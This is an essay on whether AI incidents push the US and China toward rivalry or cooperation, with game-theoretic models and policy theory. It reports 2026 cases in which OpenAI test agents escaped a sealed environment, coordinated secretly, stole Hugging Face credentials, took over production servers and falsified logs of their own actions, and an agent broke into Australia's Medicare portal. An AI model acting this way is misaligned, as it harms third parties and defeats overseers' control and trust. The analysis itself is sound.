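# Preparing for AI incidents together: whether early AI failures lead states to compete or to cooperate

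## What an AI incident is, and what happened in 2026

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out long tasks on computers and networks with little human supervision. Companies test and run thousands of them, and some have entered systems that nobody told them to enter. If an agent run by a company in one country breaks into a system in another, the second country's government may see the break-in as a fault in a technology that every country has reason to fear, or as an intrusion that the first country ordered or allowed. This interpretation matters most between rivals such as the United States and China, where it could decide whether early AI failures lead to joint precautions or to retaliation.

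In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an agent run by the American company OpenAI had broken into a government health-statistics portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia and the United States are allies, so the case shows only part of what might happen between rivals.

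### Terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or unauthorised effects outside what its operator intended or permitted. The definition sets no minimum for the damage, so it includes many small events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 cases in which the leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from the systems built to test them or made up results. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, expects such events to become a permanent condition. He takes the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and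 that leave little time to correct an error. Firms are now putting fast-acting agents into such systems.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A crisis is an incident that leaders treat as urgent and threatening enough to need decisions at the top of government. Because this definition depends on how leaders respond, a small intrusion can become a crisis even when a larger one may not.

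A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable to policymakers and the public. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible. A warning shot can happen without any lasting loss of control, and a system could in principle escape control without anybody noticing.

### Accident, misuse or attack

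A government that finds an intruder in its systems can explain it in three ways. It may be an accident, in which an operator gave an AI agent a legitimate task and the agent did harm that the operator did not want. It may be misuse by a third party, such as a criminal group that has used somebody else's AI system to attack the government. Or it may be a deliberate attack by a state.

Specialists classify AI incidents differently. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed about American and Chinese plans for a warning line, uses two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Jackson separates AI systems that misbehave from people who use AI to cause harm, and adds a more speculative category of systems that cause harm intentionally. Neither scheme separates harm caused by criminals from harm caused by states. Foreign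 ministries care most about that distinction because it determines whether an incident is a matter for a prosecutor or for talks with another government.

All these distinctions rest on intention, but the victim sees only effects. An agent that strays from its task may use the same stolen passwords and software flaws as a spy, and may pass through the same uninvolved companies' servers. Tracing the intrusion to a particular company does not by itself show who was directing its machines, since it could have been the company's managers, a hijacker or a government. A state's denial is weak evidence, because a state that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Attribution, the judgement of who or what caused an incident and whether it was deliberate, therefore depends on records that the victim usually does not hold.

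### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform on which AI developers store and share models, data and code. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, the intrusion began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. An internal research prototype, trained for persistence and never meant for release, carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

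Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's shorter account, says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. From 8 July, stuck agents left one another messages through a shared software store. They also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July, one agent collected 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

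OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, all of them meant to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI's shorter account stresses that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. An analyst at Hugging Face, or in a foreign intelligence service, could hardly have worked out this motive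 from the traces on the servers.

The word "accident" also needs some care. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the intrusion, but the agents pursued it deliberately, and Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined in after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In a dispute between states, a government could accept all of these facts and still argue about whether to call the event an accident or an attack.

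Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing its source. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Connecting the intrusion to OpenAI required both companies' records, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

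OpenAI could have found out sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the same family of tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) focuses on these missed signals. They matter for attribution because a suspicious government could take them as evidence that the company knew something was wrong and tolerated it.

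By the definitions above, this was plainly an incident. It included at least one near miss, on 13 July, when agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change that never reached the live product. The incident was probably not a loss of control. OpenAI's responders cut off much of the agents' access within hours of making the connection, and the company stopped all use of the prototype on 25 July. But OpenAI came closer to losing control than this response suggests. It had a report that every model in the prototype's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

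OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. Both were well placed to judge the danger. But the incident was a warning shot in the sense used here only if it led governments and the public to believe in a larger danger, and neither the company nor the investigator can settle whether it did.

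### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The Medicare intrusion did far less damage, but it came to the attention of a head of government. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research questions the model was supposed to answer from published figures. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

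The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). Its account draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

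Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in a review of past training and test runs that began after the Hugging Face case, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts as 84 days after the event. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

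OpenAI had sent the message to a public address for security tips that staff checked once a day, and they opened it on the afternoon of 11 September. On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. Four days later Albanese told reporters in New York that the situation was "obviously unacceptable", and his government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

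That comes close to a crisis, which OpenAI's delay helps explain and the damage does not. Albanese's sharpest complaints were about how long OpenAI had waited to tell his government and how it had chosen to do so. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologised for both the intrusion and the company's handling of it.

The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, where it is less clear what counts as an "incident". The material that agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the department had meant to be accessible. Two governments that had agreed to report "unauthorised access" to each other could disagree in good faith about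 whether such a case counted.

### Other incidents of 2026

Other developers also had incidents. Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and Google's Gemini model broke into multiple systems by guessing login credentials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

A further Australian case emerged at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the Medicare intrusion. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack the week before, this time within 48 hours. Kwon said OpenAI would now contact affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened.

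### Companies held the facts first

In both of its main cases, OpenAI held the evidence that pointed to an accident, which was the instructions it had given the agents and the logs of what they did and why. Hugging Face could see an intruder but not the test that had set it going. The Australian government could see neither the intruder nor what had set it going until OpenAI wrote to it. Even after that, on 18 September, the minister's staff were learning from news reports how soon OpenAI planned to publish other incidents, and were asking colleagues whether the Medicare case would be among them.

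A company's first account can also be wrong. According to Information Age, the e-mail of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing eight days later said much the same. But the later statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Such a correction is embarrassing between friendly governments, but a rival might well take it as proof of a cover-up.

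Bringing in outsiders helps, within limits the company sets. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information from their report. The logs were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Governments that want to warn each other therefore depend on what companies tell them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a communication line for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare case was an incident of this kind. Triolo added that both governments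 would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, if a similar intrusion in China had followed the Medicare timetable, Washington could not have warned Beijing for twelve weeks. By then, Chinese investigators might have found the intruder and drawn their own conclusions.

People disagree about what would follow from such a discovery. Some argue that early incidents will deepen rivalry unless states share evidence about them and plan jointly for bad scenarios. Others argue that a crisis can make agreement possible by frightening leaders into accepting limits they would refuse in calmer times. Sceptics of joint preparation doubt that it can achieve much, since rivals have reasons to hide what they know and to abandon a shared plan under pressure.

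## The case that early incidents deepen rivalry

The argument that early AI incidents will drive rival states apart has five steps:

1. When an incident comes to light, the government that suffered it does not know the cause.
2. It assumes the worst, because mistaking an attack for an accident costs more than mistaking an accident for an attack.
3. The state where the incident began hides some of the facts, to protect its secrets and its reputation.
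4. Politicians in both countries gain more from blaming the rival than from asking for patience.
5. Each side concludes that it needs more capable AI of its own and should tell the other less about it.

On this argument, incidents divide rival states unless something interrupts the sequence. Shared evidence that both states can check and accept could reduce the initial uncertainty, make each state less likely to assume the worst, and leave less room for concealment. Joint plans could also limit concealment by settling in advance what each side will disclose, and could give leaders an alternative to blaming the rival and building faster.

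The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers what the United States or China might do if it thought the other was about to build AI far beyond human ability. "Great powers facing such threats have sometimes lashed out in preventive wars," he writes. An editorial in China's state-run Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, complains that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have "slipped from a contest over rules into fantasies of force". All three are mainly about the race to build advanced AI, so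 the case that early incidents deepen rivalry depends on the further inference that their reasoning also applies to accidents.

### From an unclear cause to the worst assumption

RAND has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as senior American officials responding to an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Players chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. It is therefore valuable to establish who or what is responsible before responding, but an emergency may not allow the time.

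Attribution was also too slow in the seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026 for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. In the scenario, China spread propaganda that exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players could not tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to decide on a response in time. Because the designers had made China responsible, the games show how hard it is to recognise a real attack, but do not measure how often officials would mistake an accident for one. Still, officials who know that a real attack could look like an accident have a reason to distrust an innocent explanation.

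Officials might act on a suspicion they think is probably wrong, because ignoring a real attack could do much more harm than reacting to an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would lose 9 units by ignoring a real attack and 1 unit by treating an accident as an attack. If the probability of an attack is q, the expected loss is 9q from ignoring the event and 1 − q from reacting. Reacting has the lower expected loss whenever q is above 1/10, so with these numbers, officials who are 85 per cent sure that they are looking at an accident should still react.

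The result depends on a mistaken reaction doing little harm. That might be true of cutting network connections, putting cyber forces on alert or expelling a foreign company's staff, but bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could do as much harm as the attack it answered. If reacting to an accident would be as harmful as failing to react to an attack, a government should react only when an attack is more likely than an accident. So the difference in harm between the two mistakes explains suspicion and defensive measures much better than it explains war. Those measures still matter, because the rival sees them but not the reasoning behind them.

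### Concealment and blame

An innocent state has good reason to hide evidence of its innocence. The logs that would show that an intrusion was accidental would also show rival intelligence services what the AI agent could do, which software flaws it used and how its developer tests new models. OpenAI kept the right to redact its outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and a government could classify the whole record. But a guilty state would hide its records too, so the accuser learns almost nothing when a state withholds them on security grounds.

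Concern for reputation can delay disclosure even where no rivalry exists. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion because it needed to check the facts. A ministry explaining a similar event to a hostile government would also want to check the facts, and more officials would have to approve its statement. The other government would find it hard to tell careful checking from the preparation of a cover story.

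Domestic politics then makes it harder for leaders to wait. If the agent in the Medicare case had belonged to a Chinese company, the Australian prime minister's opponents could have asked why he believed Beijing's explanation, and he would have gained little by defending it. In the Societal Warfare games, players found that hostile stories about AI did not have to be convincing to spread, because the people who heard them already distrusted the government and AI companies. A public that expects the worst of a rival would be similarly easy to persuade that the rival had caused an incident.

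The Global Times editorial is an example of how this blame can develop even without an incident. It criticised *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS presents the report as a framework for explaining how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. The editorial treats it as a possible forerunner of official policy because the report discusses strikes on Chinese data centres. As evidence, the editorial notes that a CNAS co-founder later became a White House official and that the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, once worked in the White House. It acknowledges Stokes's warning that such strikes could cause severe tensions and military escalation, but does not soften its conclusion about American intentions.

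State newspapers write to persuade, so the editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. It is better evidence of the language China could readily use if an American agent broke into a Chinese data centre. The editorial also says that the danger makes open international cooperation on AI more urgent, which counts somewhat against the prediction that fear leads to secrecy.

### The security dilemma after an incident

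International-relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the second state's response then makes the first less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. After an AI incident, the victim might bar the other country's researchers, search the suspected company's networks for evidence and build its own offensive AI agents. The other government would see the ban as hostile, the search as an intrusion and the agents as a new threat.

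Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a similar bind in the race to build artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that can spy on an American project can copy the results and keep pace, but a rival that is shut out may attack before the project succeeds. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single strike.

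An incident could push governments towards such secrecy by giving supporters of existing proposals a vivid example to cite. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy. After a serious incident that the public blamed on China, the programme's supporters could argue that they had been right.

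*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which officials who expected an advantage for the first country to have AGI wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were responding to the development of an AGI, so the finding applies to an incident only if the incident makes a rival look close to having one. The Hugging Face intrusion might have made the United States look close, because a foreign analyst studying it would have learned how quickly an unreleased American model could take over a company's servers.

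Racing may also cause more incidents. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition gives states a reason to move resources from controlling AI systems to making them more capable. If they are right, racing in response to one incident makes another more likely, and each new incident happens when the two governments trust each other less.

### An illustrative assurance game

An assurance game shows how an incident can end disclosure between two states that both prefer mutual disclosure. In such a game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and otherwise prefers not to. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to disclose what they know about incidents that begin on their territory. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first in each cell and B's second.

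| | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A conceals** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best when both disclose. If only one discloses, it gets a payoff of 0, because it has exposed its secrets and embarrassments and learned nothing in return. The state that conceals gets 3, which is less than it would get if both disclosed but more than if both concealed.

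Let p be the probability A assigns to B disclosing. A's expected payoff is 4p if it discloses and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it conceals. Disclosing is better for A when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3.

If A puts the probability that B will disclose at 0.75, disclosing is worth 3.00 to A and concealing 2.75, so A discloses. Now suppose that B corrects an earlier statement about an incident, as OpenAI had to do over the credentials in the Medicare case, and A's estimate falls to 0.60. Disclosing is then worth 2.40 and concealing 2.60, so A conceals, even though it still thinks B will probably disclose and neither B's interests nor the value of cooperation has changed. When B sees A conceal, it will lower its own estimate of the probability that A will disclose. Once both states conceal, neither gains by disclosing alone, so mutual concealment is stable.

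The threshold depends entirely on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that states also face a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma, in deciding whether to race to superintelligence. In numbers that match their description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that the other will. Small losses of trust hardly matter in such a game. They matter a great deal in the disclosure game because disclosing is only slightly better than concealing if the other state discloses, but much worse if the other conceals.

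Joint plans could therefore help even without increasing trust. If the two governments agreed not to impose sanctions over each other's disclosures, the payoff for disclosing alone might rise from 0 to 1. The threshold would then fall to 1/2, and a state with an estimate of 0.60 would disclose after all. Shared fear of a danger could also change the payoffs.

There may be no such threshold. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In his model, economic growth is highest when both cooperate, yet they end up sabotaging each other. The disclosure game would become a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for concealing from an open partner were 5 instead of 3, for example because the stolen advantage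 would be decisive. Each state would then conceal even if it were certain that the other would disclose. So the case for sharing evidence depends on governments gaining more from mutual openness than from exploiting a partner's openness. This is plausible for most incidents, where the main benefit is learning about a fault that could occur anywhere, but less so for an incident that reveals how to build a much stronger model.

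### Pre-emption

Suspicion would be most dangerous if it led one state to attack another's AI programme. Writers on superintelligence often call such an attack pre-emption, but it is closer to what historians call preventive war, because it would come before the rival had the capability the attacker feared.

Katzke and Futerman argue from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. For superintelligence to give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a nuclear-armed rival could otherwise still protect itself. A rival that believed superintelligence could do this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

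They see only three ways for a state to race without serious danger of such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have little need to race them. It might hide its progress, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would make that difficult. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race would be so close that any state that slowed down for safety would risk losing.

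Some American strategists have proposed making such attacks an accepted part of deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called "mutually assured AI malfunction". Under it, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

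This proposal would make accidents harder to recognise, because an agent that broke into a rival's AI company by mistake would be doing what governments expected saboteurs to do. If the Hugging Face agents had instead broken into a leading Chinese laboratory when both governments accepted sabotage as normal, the explanation that the model was trying to understand its test would have been very unconvincing. A government that had ordered sabotage could also claim that it was another runaway test, which is just as serious a problem.

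There are good reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but points out that superintelligence is still theoretical, that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons. The paper suggests that complacency may make preventive war less likely, though it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of rogue AI.

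An incident could remove that protection. If it convinces officials that powerful AI is dangerous, it may also convince them that AI could be used as a weapon. The public might conclude that companies should be more careful, while defence ministries conclude that the rival's technology works.

Even then, a government would have to think that its rival's lead was about to become decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that superintelligence has no single threshold that guarantees victory to the country that reaches it a week early. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, so China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. The paper also gives the opposing argument, that a small lead might grow very quickly once AI can automate AI research. If an incident revealed that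 a rival had a better model, a government that expected small leads to stay small could tolerate the news, while one that expected them to grow quickly would have a reason to act at once.

Openness can make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a competition in which reliable information about each other's progress has a stabilizing effect while both states are far from AGI. Near the end, however, a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes combining verification with an arrangement for sharing the prize, so that the losing state has less reason to rush out an unsafe system.

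The five-step argument therefore needs a qualification. Evidence about what caused an incident and evidence about how strong a model has become can have opposite effects, and the same logs often contain both. A joint inquiry that published everything might settle whether an intrusion was deliberate but also convince the weaker side that it was running out of time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that depends less on what the rival reveals. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. A state that could survive a temporary lag would have less reason to strike when an incident suggested it had fallen behind.

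### Breakwater and other simulations

RAND has designed a game, Breakwater, to examine when this kind of fear would lead to attacks. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (29 April 2026) describes the game, in which the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI. The designers want to know when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other, either to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first. They also want to know how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks that players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

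RAND calls its results from the early plays initial observations and hypotheses, and they deserve no more weight than that. A simulation at this stage can reveal a route to conflict that planners had overlooked, but not how likely real governments are to take it. Breakwater also focuses on deliberate attacks. To test the five-step argument, a game would need an intrusion whose cause the players could not see, with one group able to examine shared evidence and another left to guess.

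In an older board game about AI, some teams play governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman, citing the game's developers, say that runners-up "regularly" enter direct military conflict. In both accounts, the attacks came from players who thought they were losing and feared what the winner would do. But players risked nothing by starting a war, and the game was about a race to transformative AI, so it probably overstates how readily a government would use force after an ordinary incident.

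### When both sides are afraid

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that each side will respond to an incident by seeking more capability and less openness. An incident may also make both governments afraid of the technology itself. When American agents escape from a test, Chinese officials have reason to wonder whether their own companies' agents could do the same. Root's model likewise shows that conditions for cooperation can appear when he adds growing risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

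In a mathematical model of the decision to accelerate AGI, RAND researchers weigh the perceived benefits of moving first against perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war between great powers. An incident can raise both the perceived benefits and the perceived risks, so whether fear deepens rivalry depends on which grows faster.

Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. Building therefore looks safer. Now suppose an incident raises the American estimate of losing control from 10 to 15 per cent. Officials are more frightened, but building still looks safer than holding back. Their decision changes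 only if the estimate passes 20 per cent, or if they get good evidence that China is holding back too. If the incident also made China look closer to success, the 20 per cent would rise as well.

Fear of the technology can also lead a state to act against a rival. Mazarr says that a great power might attack because it fears subjugation by a rival with superintelligence, or because it fears that superintelligence, once released, would threaten humanity as a whole. A government that was terrified of losing control of AI and thought its rival's laboratories were careless could see sabotage as a safety measure.

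These objections show that shared fear is not enough to produce cooperation, but they do not show that it must produce conflict. The five-step argument is strongest when an incident is hard to attribute, reveals a large advance by one side, and occurs when the two governments have no agreed way to exchange evidence. It is weaker when both governments recognise the same fault in their own systems. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) predicts that rivalry and mutual suspicion will continue but argues that neither country can manage the misuse of AGI or a crisis caused by autonomous agents alone. It says cooperation "will not emerge organically" and will take deliberate diplomacy. As a modest precedent, it cites the November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders reached that agreement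 without the pressure of an AI crisis.

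## The case that a crisis makes agreement possible

Some people think a bad enough crisis would give the United States and China a stronger reason to cooperate than to compete, even though they distrust each other. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), Thomas Greminger, the centre's director, suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals into talks. He points out that states with very different views of the world have worked together on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. In the past two years they have also agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime.

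Greminger wants governments to act before a disaster, but researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, doubt that they will. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international rules for AI may become politically possible only when governments and companies stand to lose more by doing nothing than by coordinating. A crisis could suddenly and publicly increase what they lose by doing nothing.

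### How a shock opens a policy window

This expectation draws on research into how governments decide which problems to work on. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent "streams". The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions, which experts and campaigners may have worked out years earlier. The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and what elected officials believe the public wants. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often brief opportunity to join the three. "Policy entrepreneurs", people inside or outside government who already favour a particular solution, use the window to link it to a problem that has suddenly gained wide attention.

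Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention to a problem can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, until policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. Even if an incident convinced the American and Chinese presidents that AI agents were dangerous, they would have nothing to sign unless someone had already drafted a rule that both could accept.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the push that a problem often needs before officials notice it. He included disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. By his definition, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm is or could be concentrated on a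 particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

The last condition probably matters because it leaves officials and companies little time to prepare their own account. The Medicare intrusion meets it poorly because OpenAI and then Australian officials knew about the intrusion well before the public did. The Hugging Face intrusion meets it better because the public learned of OpenAI's role almost as soon as the company did.

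A focusing event can weaken the power of a ministry, legislature or industry to block a decision. In quiet times, a small group of specialists, officials and companies may control both how others understand an issue and who has a say in it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this a "policy monopoly", and that it can keep policy unchanged for long periods. A disaster attracts outsiders who are angry about the result, and senior politicians take the issue over. Blocking action also becomes riskier, because whoever does it may have to answer for the next disaster. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in the US Congress, which passed a law the following year that substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to oil spills.

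The effect of a crisis does not last. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) describes how supporters of a new policy try to attach it to the event quickly, while opponents slow the process down until people start to think about what the policy would cost. An AI company that opposed a treaty could call for further study and wait, so it would not need to win the argument in the weeks after a disaster.

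Birkland also revised his own theory, which he now considers too mechanical. He argues that a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it whatever meaning suits its aims. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), his earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event. A crisis may therefore open a policy window for a proposal that makes rivalry worse. In Kingdon's terms, the existing proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI has an advantage over an international agreement that nobody has written.

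The theory also has to be extended somewhat to cover agreements between states. Kingdon developed it from interviews about American health and transport policy, and Congress could pass its oil-spill law without another country's consent. An agreement between the United States and China needs a window to be open in both capitals at once. If an incident frightened American officials but Chinese officials saw it as an American company's mistake, a window would open only in Washington. Even if both windows opened, the two governments would have to spend part of that short time persuading each other.

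### Why Chatham House's researchers see a deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues think agreement on AI needs such a shock because better summits and clearer principles cannot remove the obstacles to it. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them through international agreements. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Both governments also fear losing a race that might give the winner an advantage nobody could match. Other countries have put economic growth or access to the technology ahead of strict rules.

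International institutions are too weak to overcome this resistance. Most cannot enforce rules on powerful states or companies, and they lack the technical skill to keep up with AI. The UN decides by consensus, which tends to reduce agreements to what every member will accept. National regulators are also at a disadvantage because companies control most of the information about their models. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

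The remaining obstacle is that governments disagree about basic facts. If they cannot agree on what an AI system can do or whose tests to believe, they will struggle to write a rule and to decide whether anyone has broken it.

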